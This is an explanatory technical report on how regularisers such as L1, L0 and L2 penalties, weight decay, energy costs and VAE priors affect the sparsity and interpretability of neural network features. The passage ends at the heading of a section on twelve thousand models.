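# How Regularisers Shape the Meaning and Sparsity of Neural Network Features

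## What regularisers, hidden features and meaningful features are

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, through layers of simple units called neurons and returns an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the number a hidden neuron produces for a given input is its activation. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the data loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers.

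A regulariser is a penalty, constraint or source of noise in training that favours some solutions among those that fit the data. Engineers mostly add one to keep a network from fitting chance patterns in its training examples. Researchers also use regularisers to make networks more interpretable. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to explain a network in terms that people understand. Some methods explain a network after training, while others change the training to make the network easier to understand. The survey found that most methods of the second kind add regularisation terms. This practice rests on the stronger claim that hidden features become meaningful to people only under the right kind of regularisation.

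### The training objective and its penalties

With a penalty added, training minimises

total loss(θ) = data loss(θ) + λ · R(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, R is the penalty and λ sets how much worse a fit one accepts for a lower penalty. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights. The L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values, and L0 is the number of weights that are not zero.

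In this example, minimising the data loss alone would give one weight of 0.1 and another of 2. The data loss rises by half the squared distance that a weight moves from that value. The last two columns show where each weight ends up when the total loss is minimised with λ = 0.2.

| Penalty | Cost of 0.1 | Cost of 2 | 0.1 becomes | 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.071 | 1.43 |
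| L1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| L0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

L2's pull is proportional to the weight, so it fades as the weight shrinks. It divides both weights by 1.4, and neither reaches zero. L1's pull is the same at every size. It takes 0.2 off the large weight, but the small one reaches zero before losing that much and stays there. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) points out that the L0 penalty doesn't depend on the size of a nonzero weight. Deleting the small weight lowers the penalty by 0.2 and worsens the fit by only 0.005, while deleting the large one would worsen the fit by 2. The weights that L0 leaves in place keep their full value. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) contrasts this with L1, which produces zeros by shrinking every weight.

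L0 is hard to minimise directly because a count has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow, and trying every on-off pattern of n weights would take 2ⁿ trials. Practical methods either replace the count with something smoother or fix it in advance. TopK, for example, keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. One can apply all of these formulas to activations as well as to weights. Sparse weights mean that the network has few connections, while sparse activations mean that few neurons are active on any one input.

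Weight decay resembles the L2 penalty and often goes by the same name, but it is an update rule. Each step shrinks every weight by a small fraction λ, then applies the update from the data loss. The two methods are equivalent under plain gradient descent. The slope of the penalty (λ′/2)w² is λ′w, so a step of size α subtracts αλ′w, which is decay by the fraction λ = αλ′. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed that the two methods differ under Adam, a popular optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of how large its gradients have been. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too. If two weights are equal but one typically has gradients a hundred times larger, the penalty shrinks that weight by roughly a hundredth as much. Decay applied outside the loss shrinks both by the same fraction, and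 Loshchilov and Hutter named this version AdamW. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) includes gradient descent with momentum among the cases where the equivalence fails. Two experiments that both report "weight decay" may therefore have regularised their features differently.

### Why the data loss leaves the hidden layer open

Many different settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes no output. With ReLU, the activation function that passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 also leaves the output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that swapping works for any activation function, but rescaling fails for smooth ones such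 as the sigmoid. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a symmetry in general as a change g to the weights θ such that f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x.

These changes can transform the hidden layer. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, the symmetries in their catalogue reduce to scaling features, duplicating them, and adding new ones whose effects on the output cancel. They compared hidden layers by which inputs produce similar activation patterns. One can take a network built for one task, add the hidden neurons of a network built for another, set their outgoing weights so that their effects cancel, and scale up their activations until they dominate the layer. The output stays the same, but the hidden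 layer almost perfectly resembles that of the other network.

All these versions have the same data loss, so which one training reaches depends on the starting weights, the optimiser or a regulariser. A neuron with incoming weight 4 and outgoing weight 0.25 passes positive inputs through unchanged, and so does a neuron with both weights at 1, but their L2 penalties (the sums of their squared weights) are 16.06 and 2. Theiss and colleagues showed that choosing the smallest sum of squared weights can leave a single hidden geometry, under conditions that include a ReLU-like activation function and a kind of independence among the features. In that geometry, the cancelling neurons disappear and each remaining feature is weighted in proportion to its contribution to the output.

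The theorem does not show that people can interpret a hidden layer, though, even if the layer is unique. Different penalties also determine different properties of the layer. The minimum L2 penalty is 2 for both one such neuron and two half-strength copies of it, whereas the L1 penalty is 2 for the single neuron and about 2.83 for the pair.

### Features, neurons and superposition

Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions. If any function of the input counts, a mixture of "cat" and "car" is as good a feature as either alone. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes properties that a protein-folding network might detect before chemists have a concept for them. They leaned towards defining features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably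 give a neuron of its own, and admitted that this is slightly circular. This report uses a looser definition, in which a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of hidden activations, whether or not anyone understands the property.

The standard example of a direction comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", which suggests that gender corresponds to a direction. The neuron basis is the set of coordinate axes of a hidden layer, one axis per neuron. Some features lie along an axis, such as the curves detected by individual neurons in the early layers of vision networks. The gender direction does not lie along any axis, and there is no reason to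 expect it to, since nothing in the design of a word embedding makes the axes different from other directions.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one understandable property. In a small language model trained on children's stories, *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) found one neuron that responds to loud noises and another that responds to the moral at the end of a story. A neuron that responded to both cats and cars would be polysemantic.

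In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold five features if their directions are spaced 72 degrees apart, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues observed in tiny trained networks. The overlap causes interference. When only one feature is active, reading off either of its neighbours gives 0.31 instead of 0, while the two features further away give negative readings, which a ReLU removes. These errors seldom do much harm if the features seldom occur together. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

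A layer in superposition must have polysemantic neurons because it represents more features than it has neurons. However, a layer can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, if two neurons represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the features do not overlap because their directions are perpendicular, but each neuron's value still depends on both features.

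### Sparse, aligned and meaningful

Sparsity, alignment and meaningfulness are easy to confuse. A feature is sparse if it is active on few inputs, aligned if its direction runs along a single neuron's axis, and meaningful if a person can say what it stands for. A neuron that tracked the overall brightness of a photograph would be aligned and meaningful but not sparse, because it would be active on almost every picture. The gender direction is meaningful but not aligned. Sparse activity does not guarantee meaning either. Korznikov and colleagues cite mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few blocks of the network on each input but still have polysemantic units. They also cite SoLU, an activation function that lowers average activity and can hide polysemantic neurons without removing them.

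The distinction matters because there is no formula for whether a person can understand a feature. Designers therefore have to choose a penalty that encourages something computable, such as sparsity, and hope that the resulting features will also be meaningful.

### How researchers measure meaning

The nearest thing to such a formula for image classifiers is class selectivity, which compares a unit's response to its favourite category with its response to the rest. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, average the unit's activation over each class and compute

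selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

where μ_max is the largest class average, μ_rest is the mean response to the other classes and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. Equal responses to all classes give 0, and a unit that responds to one class alone scores 1. Because the index has a usable slope, it can itself serve as a penalty. It is a narrow measure, however. A unit with some information about many classes scores low, as Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge, and a curve detector might well do so too, though people have no trouble understanding it. A high score also says little about importance. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that in a trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, deleting the most selective units hurt accuracy less than deleting units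 at random.

Language models have no such list of classes, so researchers use a second language model to write the descriptions. In a method from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron, described the pattern, and then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the activation predictions with cheaper yes-or-no questions. "Detection" asks whether a passage activates the unit, and "fuzzing" asks whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that this approach is about 150 times cheaper.

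Korznikov and colleagues compute their AutoInterp score from 100 randomly chosen neurons. GPT-4o-mini describes each neuron from the passages that activate it most, then uses only that description to predict which of 20 new passages activate it. Half of them do, so guessing gives 0.5. The score is the average accuracy. Their ordinary network scored 0.667, and a network of the same width in which a TopK rule left eight neurons active per layer scored 0.866.

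Comparing such numbers across studies requires checking the mix of passages in each. The version in *SAEBench* (2025) uses 14 passages, ten of them random, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a score based on a written description depends on how the description was generated.

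People can also judge a feature by reading the passages that activate it. Korznikov and colleagues did this for 20 random neurons and saw a specific concept in every one, such as "planning verbs". However, the sample was small, and the people who built the model judged the results. The choice of passages also matters. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to be specific but fail on passages that activate it more weakly.

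A readable unit may not reflect anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the Pythia language models and on versions of the same models with random weights. An SAE is a wide one-hidden-layer network that rebuilds another network's activations from a few active units. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the SAE units from the trained and random networks had similar scores on fuzzing, an automated measure of interpretability. However, the units from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens (words or pieces of words) and, unlike those from the trained networks, did not become more abstract in later layers.

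### When the shared thing is a word

A description can also be wrong about the level at which a unit responds. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) makes the level explicit, with separate notation for an exact string, the variants of a word and a field of related meanings. A neuron might be active for "bank" both in a sentence about lenders and in one about rivers. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tested whether such a neuron responds to the word itself, rather than to two unrelated concepts that the network has compressed into one neuron, which is the usual explanation.

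Ait Hou and Hwa took 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs and compared neuron activations across pairs of sentences. Some pairs shared both word and sense, some shared only the word, some shared only the sense (through a synonym), and some shared neither. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. In GPT-2, the gap as a share of the range between the most and least similar pairs is 0.71 in the raw token embeddings, 0.74 in the first layer and 0.29 in the last. The influence of word form therefore seems to come from the input and to be much reduced by the later layers.

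SAEs do not remove the rest. Between 18 and 36% of the SAE features active on these words failed to separate the two senses, and a dictionary four times as large did about as badly. One such feature was active for 232 different ambiguous words and on 47.5% of all inputs, and its automatic label was about "intensifying adjectives and adverbs". Ait Hou and Hwa count it as a feature for word form, but a feature active on nearly half of all inputs can hardly be detecting the form of any one word. The label is wrong whether or not the feature detects word form.

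This calls for a limited correction. Among the neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic, about 57% of the activating pairs of inputs shared a word, but this figure applies only to ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted the scores for GPT-2, 6.5 to 10.4% of the flagged neurons changed status. They regard this as a lower bound and do not deny that genuine superposition exists. A neuron that looks polysemantic may be monosemantic for a word, but the opposite error is also possible, because a unit with a conceptual label may respond to little more than spelling.

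### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest form of the claim is that networks trained without a regulariser have no meaningful features. One clear counterexample would refute it. The claim is substantive only if it is about regularisers that somebody deliberately adds, because starting weights and optimisers also favour some equivalent networks over others, so no training is free of preferences.

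A more modest version of the claim is that a network has more meaningful features with a regulariser than without one. To test this, we need a comparison in which little else changes, like the one between 0.667 and 0.866 at equal width.

On the weakest version of the claim, a regulariser only moves existing features into a readable form. If researchers score only single neurons, this is hard to distinguish from helping the network learn new meaningful features. A meaningful direction spread over forty neurons doesn't count towards the score until a penalty aligns it with one of them. The score then rises even though the network represents nothing new. To distinguish the two cases, researchers have to search the unregularised network for meaningful directions that don't align with single neurons. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which has its own sparsity constraint.

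## Why some penalties pick out single neurons and others do not

A regulariser can align features with single neurons only if its value depends on the features' directions, which is not true of several common penalties.

### Rotating a hidden layer

Suppose a linear layer has one neuron for cats and another for cars. We can rotate its activations by 45° and have the next layer undo the rotation. If R is the rotation, the activations z become Rz and the next layer's weights W become WRᵀ. Since WRᵀRz = Wz, the outputs and the data loss stay the same, but each neuron now responds to both cats and cars.

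Rotating the readable code by 45 degrees changes the activations for a picture of a cat from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). The sum of their squares stays at 1 because rotation preserves length, so an L2 penalty on activity does not favour the readable code. Neither does an L2 penalty on weights, since each row of W also keeps its length, nor a penalty that pulls the activations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. L1 and L0 penalties do favour the readable code, because rotation raises the sum of absolute activations from 1 to 1.41 and the number of active neurons from 1 to 2.

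This argument holds in full only for linear layers. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and the next layer can't undo a rotation once the ReLU has set the negative values to zero. This makes the neuron directions different from other directions, but it doesn't determine which features will lie along them.

### Sparse coding of natural images

The classic demonstration of a penalty that chooses axes comes from neuroscience. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain simple cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle. They described each image I as a weighted sum of learned patterns φᵢ and minimised, in effect,

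cost = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The activity aᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the image, σ is a scaling constant, and S is a function such as |x| or log(1 + x²). With |x|, the second term is an L1 penalty on activity. With log(1 + x²) and σ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 for the code (1, 0) and 0.81 for its rotated version, so this choice also favours the axes. Olshausen and Field got similar results with every S they tried.

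Training alternates between two steps. For each image, the algorithm holds the patterns fixed and finds the activities with the lowest total loss. It then adjusts the patterns slightly to lower the average loss over many images. These steps alone could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, for example by doubling every pattern and halving every activity. Olshausen and Field prevented this by continually adjusting the size of each pattern so that all the activities kept the same variance.

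They trained 192 patterns on about 400,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery. The patterns started out random, and nearly all of them turned into small edges or bars, each with its own position, angle and scale. They resembled the patterns that simple cells respond to but were less elongated, on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells. Under the same penalty, activity was also sparser with the learned patterns than with random ones. Kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, was 20 with the learned patterns and 7 with the random ones.

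Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions that capture as much variance as possible, gives different patterns on natural images. They spread across the whole patch, and most resemble no known cell in the cortex. The method uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, so, as Olshausen and Field point out, its patterns look the same if the images are scrambled to destroy the edges but preserve those correlations. Finding the edges required a penalty that depends on more than pairwise correlations.

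The result also depended on using images that contain edges. When Olshausen and Field built artificial images from a few known patterns at a time, the algorithm recovered those patterns, even ones that were not perpendicular to each other. The penalty finds sparse directions if the data have them. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focused on codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders now use such codes for the activations of language models.

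### When an L1 penalty prefers mixed neurons

On other data, the same kind of penalty favours the wrong axes. Take two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each uniform between −1 and 1, such as the horizontal and vertical position of an object. An object always has a position, so neither factor is sparse. If each neuron represents one factor, the average L1 penalty is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the axes are rotated by 45°, the neurons represent (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2, and the average penalty falls to 0.94, so the penalty favours neurons that mix the two factors.

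Suppose that each factor is present with probability p and is otherwise zero. The average L1 penalty is then p for the aligned code and √2 · p(1 − p/3) for the turned code, so the aligned code has the lower penalty when p is below about 0.88. An L1 penalty therefore favours giving single neurons to properties that are absent from many inputs, such as an edge at one spot, but can fail to do so for properties that are always present.

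In simulations with six independent, uniform factors, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, found that sparsity penalties on activity left neurons responding to mixtures of factors at every strength they tried. A sparsity penalty on weights didn't separate the factors either. With six mutually exclusive categories instead, an L1 penalty on activity gave the categories separate neurons.

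### Non-negative activity with an energy cost

For factors that are always present, Whittington and colleagues proposed constraints from biology. A neuron's firing rate can't be negative, and firing uses energy. They measured this energy as the sum of squared activations, the same L2 penalty that does not single out any axes in an unconstrained linear layer.

The combination works because each neuron needs an offset to stay non-negative. Suppose again that e₁ and e₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. A neuron that represents e₁ alone needs an offset of 1. Its average energy is its variance plus its squared mean, or 1/3 + 1 = 1.33, so two such neurons use 2.67. After a 45° rotation, each neuron still has a variance of 1/3, so any change in energy comes from the offset. Each neuron's value can now fall to −1.41, when both factors are at an extreme, so it needs an offset of 1.41.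 Its energy rises to 1/3 + 2 = 2.33, and the pair use 4.67.

Whittington and colleagues proved this for any number of independent factors. Let the activations be z = Me + b, where M holds the weights from factors to neurons and b the offsets. If each factor ranges from −a to a with variance σ², and the neurons have total variance C, the lowest possible average energy for a given M is

(1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ| |Mⱼₗ|

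where j runs over neurons and k and l run over pairs of different factors. The second term is zero only if no neuron has nonzero weights from two factors.

Holding C fixed stops the network from saving energy by shrinking all its activations. In training, an L2 penalty on the weights prevents this, since smaller activations would need larger outgoing weights. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) likewise describes an energy penalty as fixing the scale of a code and non-negativity as fixing its rotation.

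A second theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the factors. It requires the mixing directions to be perpendicular and equal in length, which is roughly true of random mixtures with many more observations than factors. Neither theorem limits how many neurons can represent each factor, because splitting a neuron into weaker copies need not increase the L2 penalty.

### Tests of the energy theory

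In the simplest experiment, Whittington and colleagues generated six independent factors, mixed them with a random rotation, and trained a network with 188 hidden neurons to output six new mixtures of the same factors. They measured the mutual information between each neuron and each factor, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A neuron scored well if most of its information was about a single factor.

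With non-negativity and L2 penalties on both activity and weights, the hidden layer split into separate groups of neurons, one for each factor. Removing any of these three constraints left the neurons mixed, on average over five training runs. The plotted mutual information suggests a large effect, because the scale runs up to 2.25 with the constraints and only to 0.6 without them.

The unconstrained network had still learned all six factors. Its six outputs were different random mixtures of the factors, so each factor could be recovered by combining the outputs, which are linear combinations of the hidden neurons. The constraints moved the factors onto separate neurons without adding to what the layer represented. This supports the weakest version of the claim about regularisers, that they make existing features readable.

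Networks with five hidden layers gave similar results, except when Whittington and colleagues cubed the inputs, so that the network had to undo a nonlinear change. Then only the later layers had specialised neurons. They suggest that early layers can't specialise while they are still undoing this change. Autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their own input, also separated the factors, even when a random network had mixed them nonlinearly.

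The hardest test used Shapes3D, a set of synthetic images with six known factors. The network was a variational autoencoder, whose loss already limits the size of the activations. Adding a ReLU to the hidden code of a standard version separated the factors better, and so did increasing the weight penalty in the version with the new constraints. The designers of all these tests knew the right factors in advance, but nobody knows them for photographs or text, so the results don't show that people would find the neurons of an ordinary network meaningful.

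### A cheaper code that mixes factors

The second theorem originally also covered nonlinear codes, but Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof. In a corrected version of the paper, Whittington and colleagues restrict the theorem to activations that are a linear function of the factors and give a counterexample that shows why the restriction is needed.

The counterexample has four ReLU neurons. One is active when (e₁ + e₂)/√2 is positive and another when it is negative. The other two split (e₁ − e₂)/√2 in the same way. Every neuron depends on both factors, but none needs an offset because each stays at zero when its partner is active. When the squared outgoing weights sum to 4, this code has an average energy of 0.67, the lowest possible for any non-negative code with that sum. The best linear code with the same sum has an average energy of 1.33, which is half the 2.67 above because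 the outgoing weights are larger here.

The rotation problem returns with the split code. Its energy is (e₁ + e₂)²/2 + (e₁ − e₂)²/2, which equals e₁² + e₂². A split code aligned with the two factors would have the same energy, so the penalty does not favour either code. Ordinary ReLU networks can compute split codes, and only experiments support the theory for these networks.

In the retina, some cells signal increases in a quantity and others signal decreases. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) uses a related theory to explain why this splitting is efficient for the retina's dense codes but not for the cortex's sparse codes. It also shows that if the neurons' responses differ enough from one another, the best overall pattern of similarities between inputs determines what each neuron responds to.

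### Range matters more than independence

These proofs require independent factors, but few real-world properties are independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that linear codes can represent factors in separate neurons even when the factors are not independent. This depends mostly on whether the factors reach their extreme values together.

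An offset only has to be large enough to cover the lowest value the neuron would reach. For uncorrelated factors, a mixed neuron uses less energy than two separate ones if b² < b₁² + b₂², where b is the offset of the mixed neuron and b₁ and b₂ are those of the separate neurons. If both factors can be at their lowest together, a neuron that adds them needs b = b₁ + b₂, and its square is always larger than b₁² + b₂². If the factors are never at their lowest together, b can be small enough for the mixed neuron to use less energy.

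In each of these three datasets, both factors range from −1 to 1.

| Values that occur together | Correlation | Energy, aligned | Energy, turned 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the square | 0 | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Only the four corners; the factors agree 90% of the time | 0.8 | 4 | 6 |
| Anywhere in the diamond \|e₁\| + \|e₂\| ≤ 1 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.33 |

In the diamond, the factors are uncorrelated, but one must be near zero whenever the other is at an extreme. A neuron rotated by 45° therefore never falls below −0.71, and the mixed code incurs a smaller penalty than the aligned one. In the middle row, the factors are strongly correlated, but the aligned code still incurs the smaller penalty because every combination of extreme values occurs.

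Correlation does enter the exact condition. Shift each factor so that its mean is zero, and choose its sign so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The best linear code gives every neuron at most one factor if, for every set of mixing weights w,

(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

where s stands for the shifted factors, each minimum is over the dataset, and the angle brackets mean an average. If the inequality points the other way for even one w, the best code is at least partly mixed. The strength of the weight penalty doesn't appear in the condition.

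When two uncorrelated factors range from −1 to 1, the neurons specialise if a rubber band stretched around all the data points would enclose the circle of radius 1. The square encloses this circle, but the diamond does not. The square would still enclose it with all four corners cut off, as long as each cut removed no more than about 4% of the square's area.

The theorem assumes that the layer has more neurons than factors. It therefore doesn't apply to superposition.

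### Cutting corners in trained networks

Dorrell and colleagues found that removing a single critical data point could change the best code of a linear network from specialised to mixed. Across many generated datasets, their condition predicted which codes would be mixed, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

Dorrell and colleagues also tested networks that the theorem doesn't cover. In one task, a network with 25 ReLU neurons saw a 9 × 9 image with one lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions held the pixel and which of nine positions it had within that region. With L2 penalties on activity and weights, and with all combinations of region and position equally common, separate neurons represented the two answers. Removing one combination from a corner of the range made no difference. Removing more from the corner produced mixed neurons, but removing combinations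 along the diagonal did not. Correlating the answers by repeating some combinations caused less mixing than removing corner combinations did at the same level of statistical dependence. An autoencoder trained on naturalistic images showed the same pattern.

The distinction may also explain why grid cells, neurons in the brain that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves around, behaved differently in two experiments. In one, they continued to represent only position when the animals learned where to find rewards. In the other, their firing shifted towards the rewards. Reward and position were correlated in both experiments, but only the second made some combinations impossible, by keeping the rewards in fixed places. Dorrell and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to keep track of both position and reward in simulated rooms. As they increased the share of rooms with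 rewards in fixed places, the networks' neurons stayed specialised until every room had fixed rewards.

### What this means for correlated concepts

Correlation alone therefore need not prevent readable neurons. Most photographs of beaches are sunny, but some show cloudy beaches, some show sunny streets, and some show neither sun nor sand. If all four combinations occur, the energy penalty still favours separate neurons for "beach" and "sunny".

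This depends on the network fitting the rare cases, which the theorem guarantees by assuming perfect reconstruction. Dorrell and colleagues relaxed that assumption on a dataset of four corners, one of which had a probability of only 1%. The neurons specialised when errors were penalised heavily, but with a lighter penalty the network did not fit the rare corner and its neurons mixed the factors. If cloudy beaches are rare enough, a network may also fail to fit them, because the reduction in error would not offset the extra energy use.

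Some combinations of concepts never occur because one concept implies another. Suppose that 10% of images show a dog and another 20% show some other animal. A neuron for "dog" and a neuron for "animal", each with an activation of 1 when its concept is present, use an average energy of 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. If the second neuron represents "animal other than a dog" instead, the total falls to 0.3. Reading out "animal" then requires adding the two neurons' activations, which takes larger weights, so the best code may be a compromise. But "dog" and "animal" violate the inequality, so the best linear code is at least partly mixed however strong the weight penalty is.

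A person can easily understand a neuron for "animal other than a dog", which counts as mixed only because the list of factors contains "dog" and "animal". Mutually exclusive concepts, such as "dog" and "cat", do not have this problem. Whittington and colleagues proved that when exactly one of a set of equally common categories is present at a time, giving each category its own neuron still minimises the penalty.

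A neuron can also appear to mix several variables because the researcher has left one out of the analysis. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron came to represent just one object. When they repeated the analysis using only two of the objects, the neurons for the third seemed to respond to a mixture of those two.

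## Penalties on the overall distribution of a representation

The penalties in the previous section apply to individual activations or weights. Other regularisers push the distribution of hidden vectors, one per input, towards a chosen shape, usually a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. Researchers have used such targets to give each neuron one meaning and to stop networks from giving every input the same vector.

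### The β-VAE

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code. For each dimension j of the code, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a noise level σⱼ. Training adds random noise of that size to the mean before passing the code to the decoder. The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, minimises the average over inputs of

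reconstruction error + β · ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

The part after β is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It compares the noisy code for one input with the prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The term μⱼ² pulls the codes towards zero. The terms σⱼ² − log σⱼ² are smallest when σⱼ is 1, so making a code more precise by reducing σⱼ below 1 increases the penalty. Cutting σⱼ from 0.2 to 0.1, for example, adds about 0.68. A dimension with mean 0 and noise level 1 for every input adds nothing to the penalty and carries no information. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and a larger β penalises information more heavily.

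Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, split the average penalty into two parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(x; z) is the information that the code z carries about the input x. The other part is the distance between the overall distribution of codes, q(z), and the prior, p(z). The prior's dimensions are independent, so penalising this distance pushes the code's dimensions towards independence. Researchers hoped that this would produce a disentangled representation, in which each dimension follows one factor of variation, such as an object's size or colour.

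### How the noise chooses axes

The VAE's prior favours no particular axes, because a round Gaussian is the same after any rotation. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traced the VAE's preference for certain axes to its noise. The encoder gives each dimension its own noise level but does not let the noise in different dimensions be correlated, so the noise around a code can stretch along an axis but not along a diagonal. Engineers probably adopted this design, called a diagonal posterior, for convenience.

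In one example, noise with variances s₁ and s₂ in two code dimensions adds 50s₁ + 3s₂ to the reconstruction error. When the noise is small, the penalty on it depends only on the product s₁s₂. If that product is 0.0001, the lowest added error is 0.245, reached by putting less noise in the first dimension, which affects the output more. Rotating the code by 45° and letting the decoder undo the rotation changes the added error to 30.5s₁ + 22.5s₂. Noise in either dimension now adds substantial error, and the lowest added error for the same penalty rises to 0.524.

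In general, the error is lowest when different code dimensions change the output in perpendicular directions. Rolínek and colleagues proved this for small changes in nonlinear decoders, assuming that each dimension is either precise or pure noise that the decoder ignores. In their experiments, a simplified penalty based on this assumption stayed within 3% of the real one for over 90% of training. With a linear decoder, the VAE finds the same directions as principal component analysis.

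They tested the explanation by allowing correlated noise, so that rotating the representation no longer changed the objective. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes with known factors, a β-VAE scored 0.33 for disentanglement on a scale from 0 to 1. With correlated noise it scored 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. On a synthetic task with two factors and a linear mapping, the β-VAE scored 0.99 with uncorrelated noise and 0.71 with correlated noise, and the plain autoencoder also scored 0.71. Without the restriction to uncorrelated noise, the Gaussian prior seems to have contributed little to alignment.

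This mechanism separates factors by how strongly they affect the output, which may have little to do with meaning. If two factors have perpendicular effects of equal strength, their mixtures do too, so the noise doesn't favour a code that separates the factors over one that mixes them. An object's horizontal and vertical positions may be such a pair. Even when the strengths differ, principal components can be hard to interpret. In natural images, for example, they are patterns spread across whole patches.

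### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved that no target distribution with independent dimensions can identify the true factors by itself. If the data come from two or more independent factors z, there are infinitely many invertible transformations f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet every dimension of f(z) changes when any single factor changes.

The proof constructs f in four steps:

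1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which gives independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian. The factors now form a round Gaussian cloud.
3. Rotate the cloud with a matrix that has no zero entries. This mixes all the factors but leaves the cloud's distribution unchanged.
4. Reverse the first two steps to return to the original distribution.

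If two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and both equal 0.5, their Gaussian values are (0, 0), rotation leaves them there, and f returns (0.5, 0.5). If only the second factor rises to 0.84, the Gaussian values become (0, 1), a 45° rotation gives (−0.71, 0.71), and f returns (0.24, 0.76), so both dimensions of the new code change.

A generator that takes z and one that takes f(z) and first undoes f can produce exactly the same images, so the images alone cannot determine which code contains the real factors. Penalties on activity cannot help either, because any function of the code, including its L1 penalty or its energy, has the same average for z and f(z). The energy theorems in the previous section avoid the problem by covering only linear codes, whereas f is generally nonlinear.

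The theorem rules out recovery without assumptions about both the model and the data, but not recovery with them. It therefore supports the view that something besides fitting the data must select meaningful features, though this could be a penalty, the network's architecture, or information about how the data arose.

### Twelve thousand models

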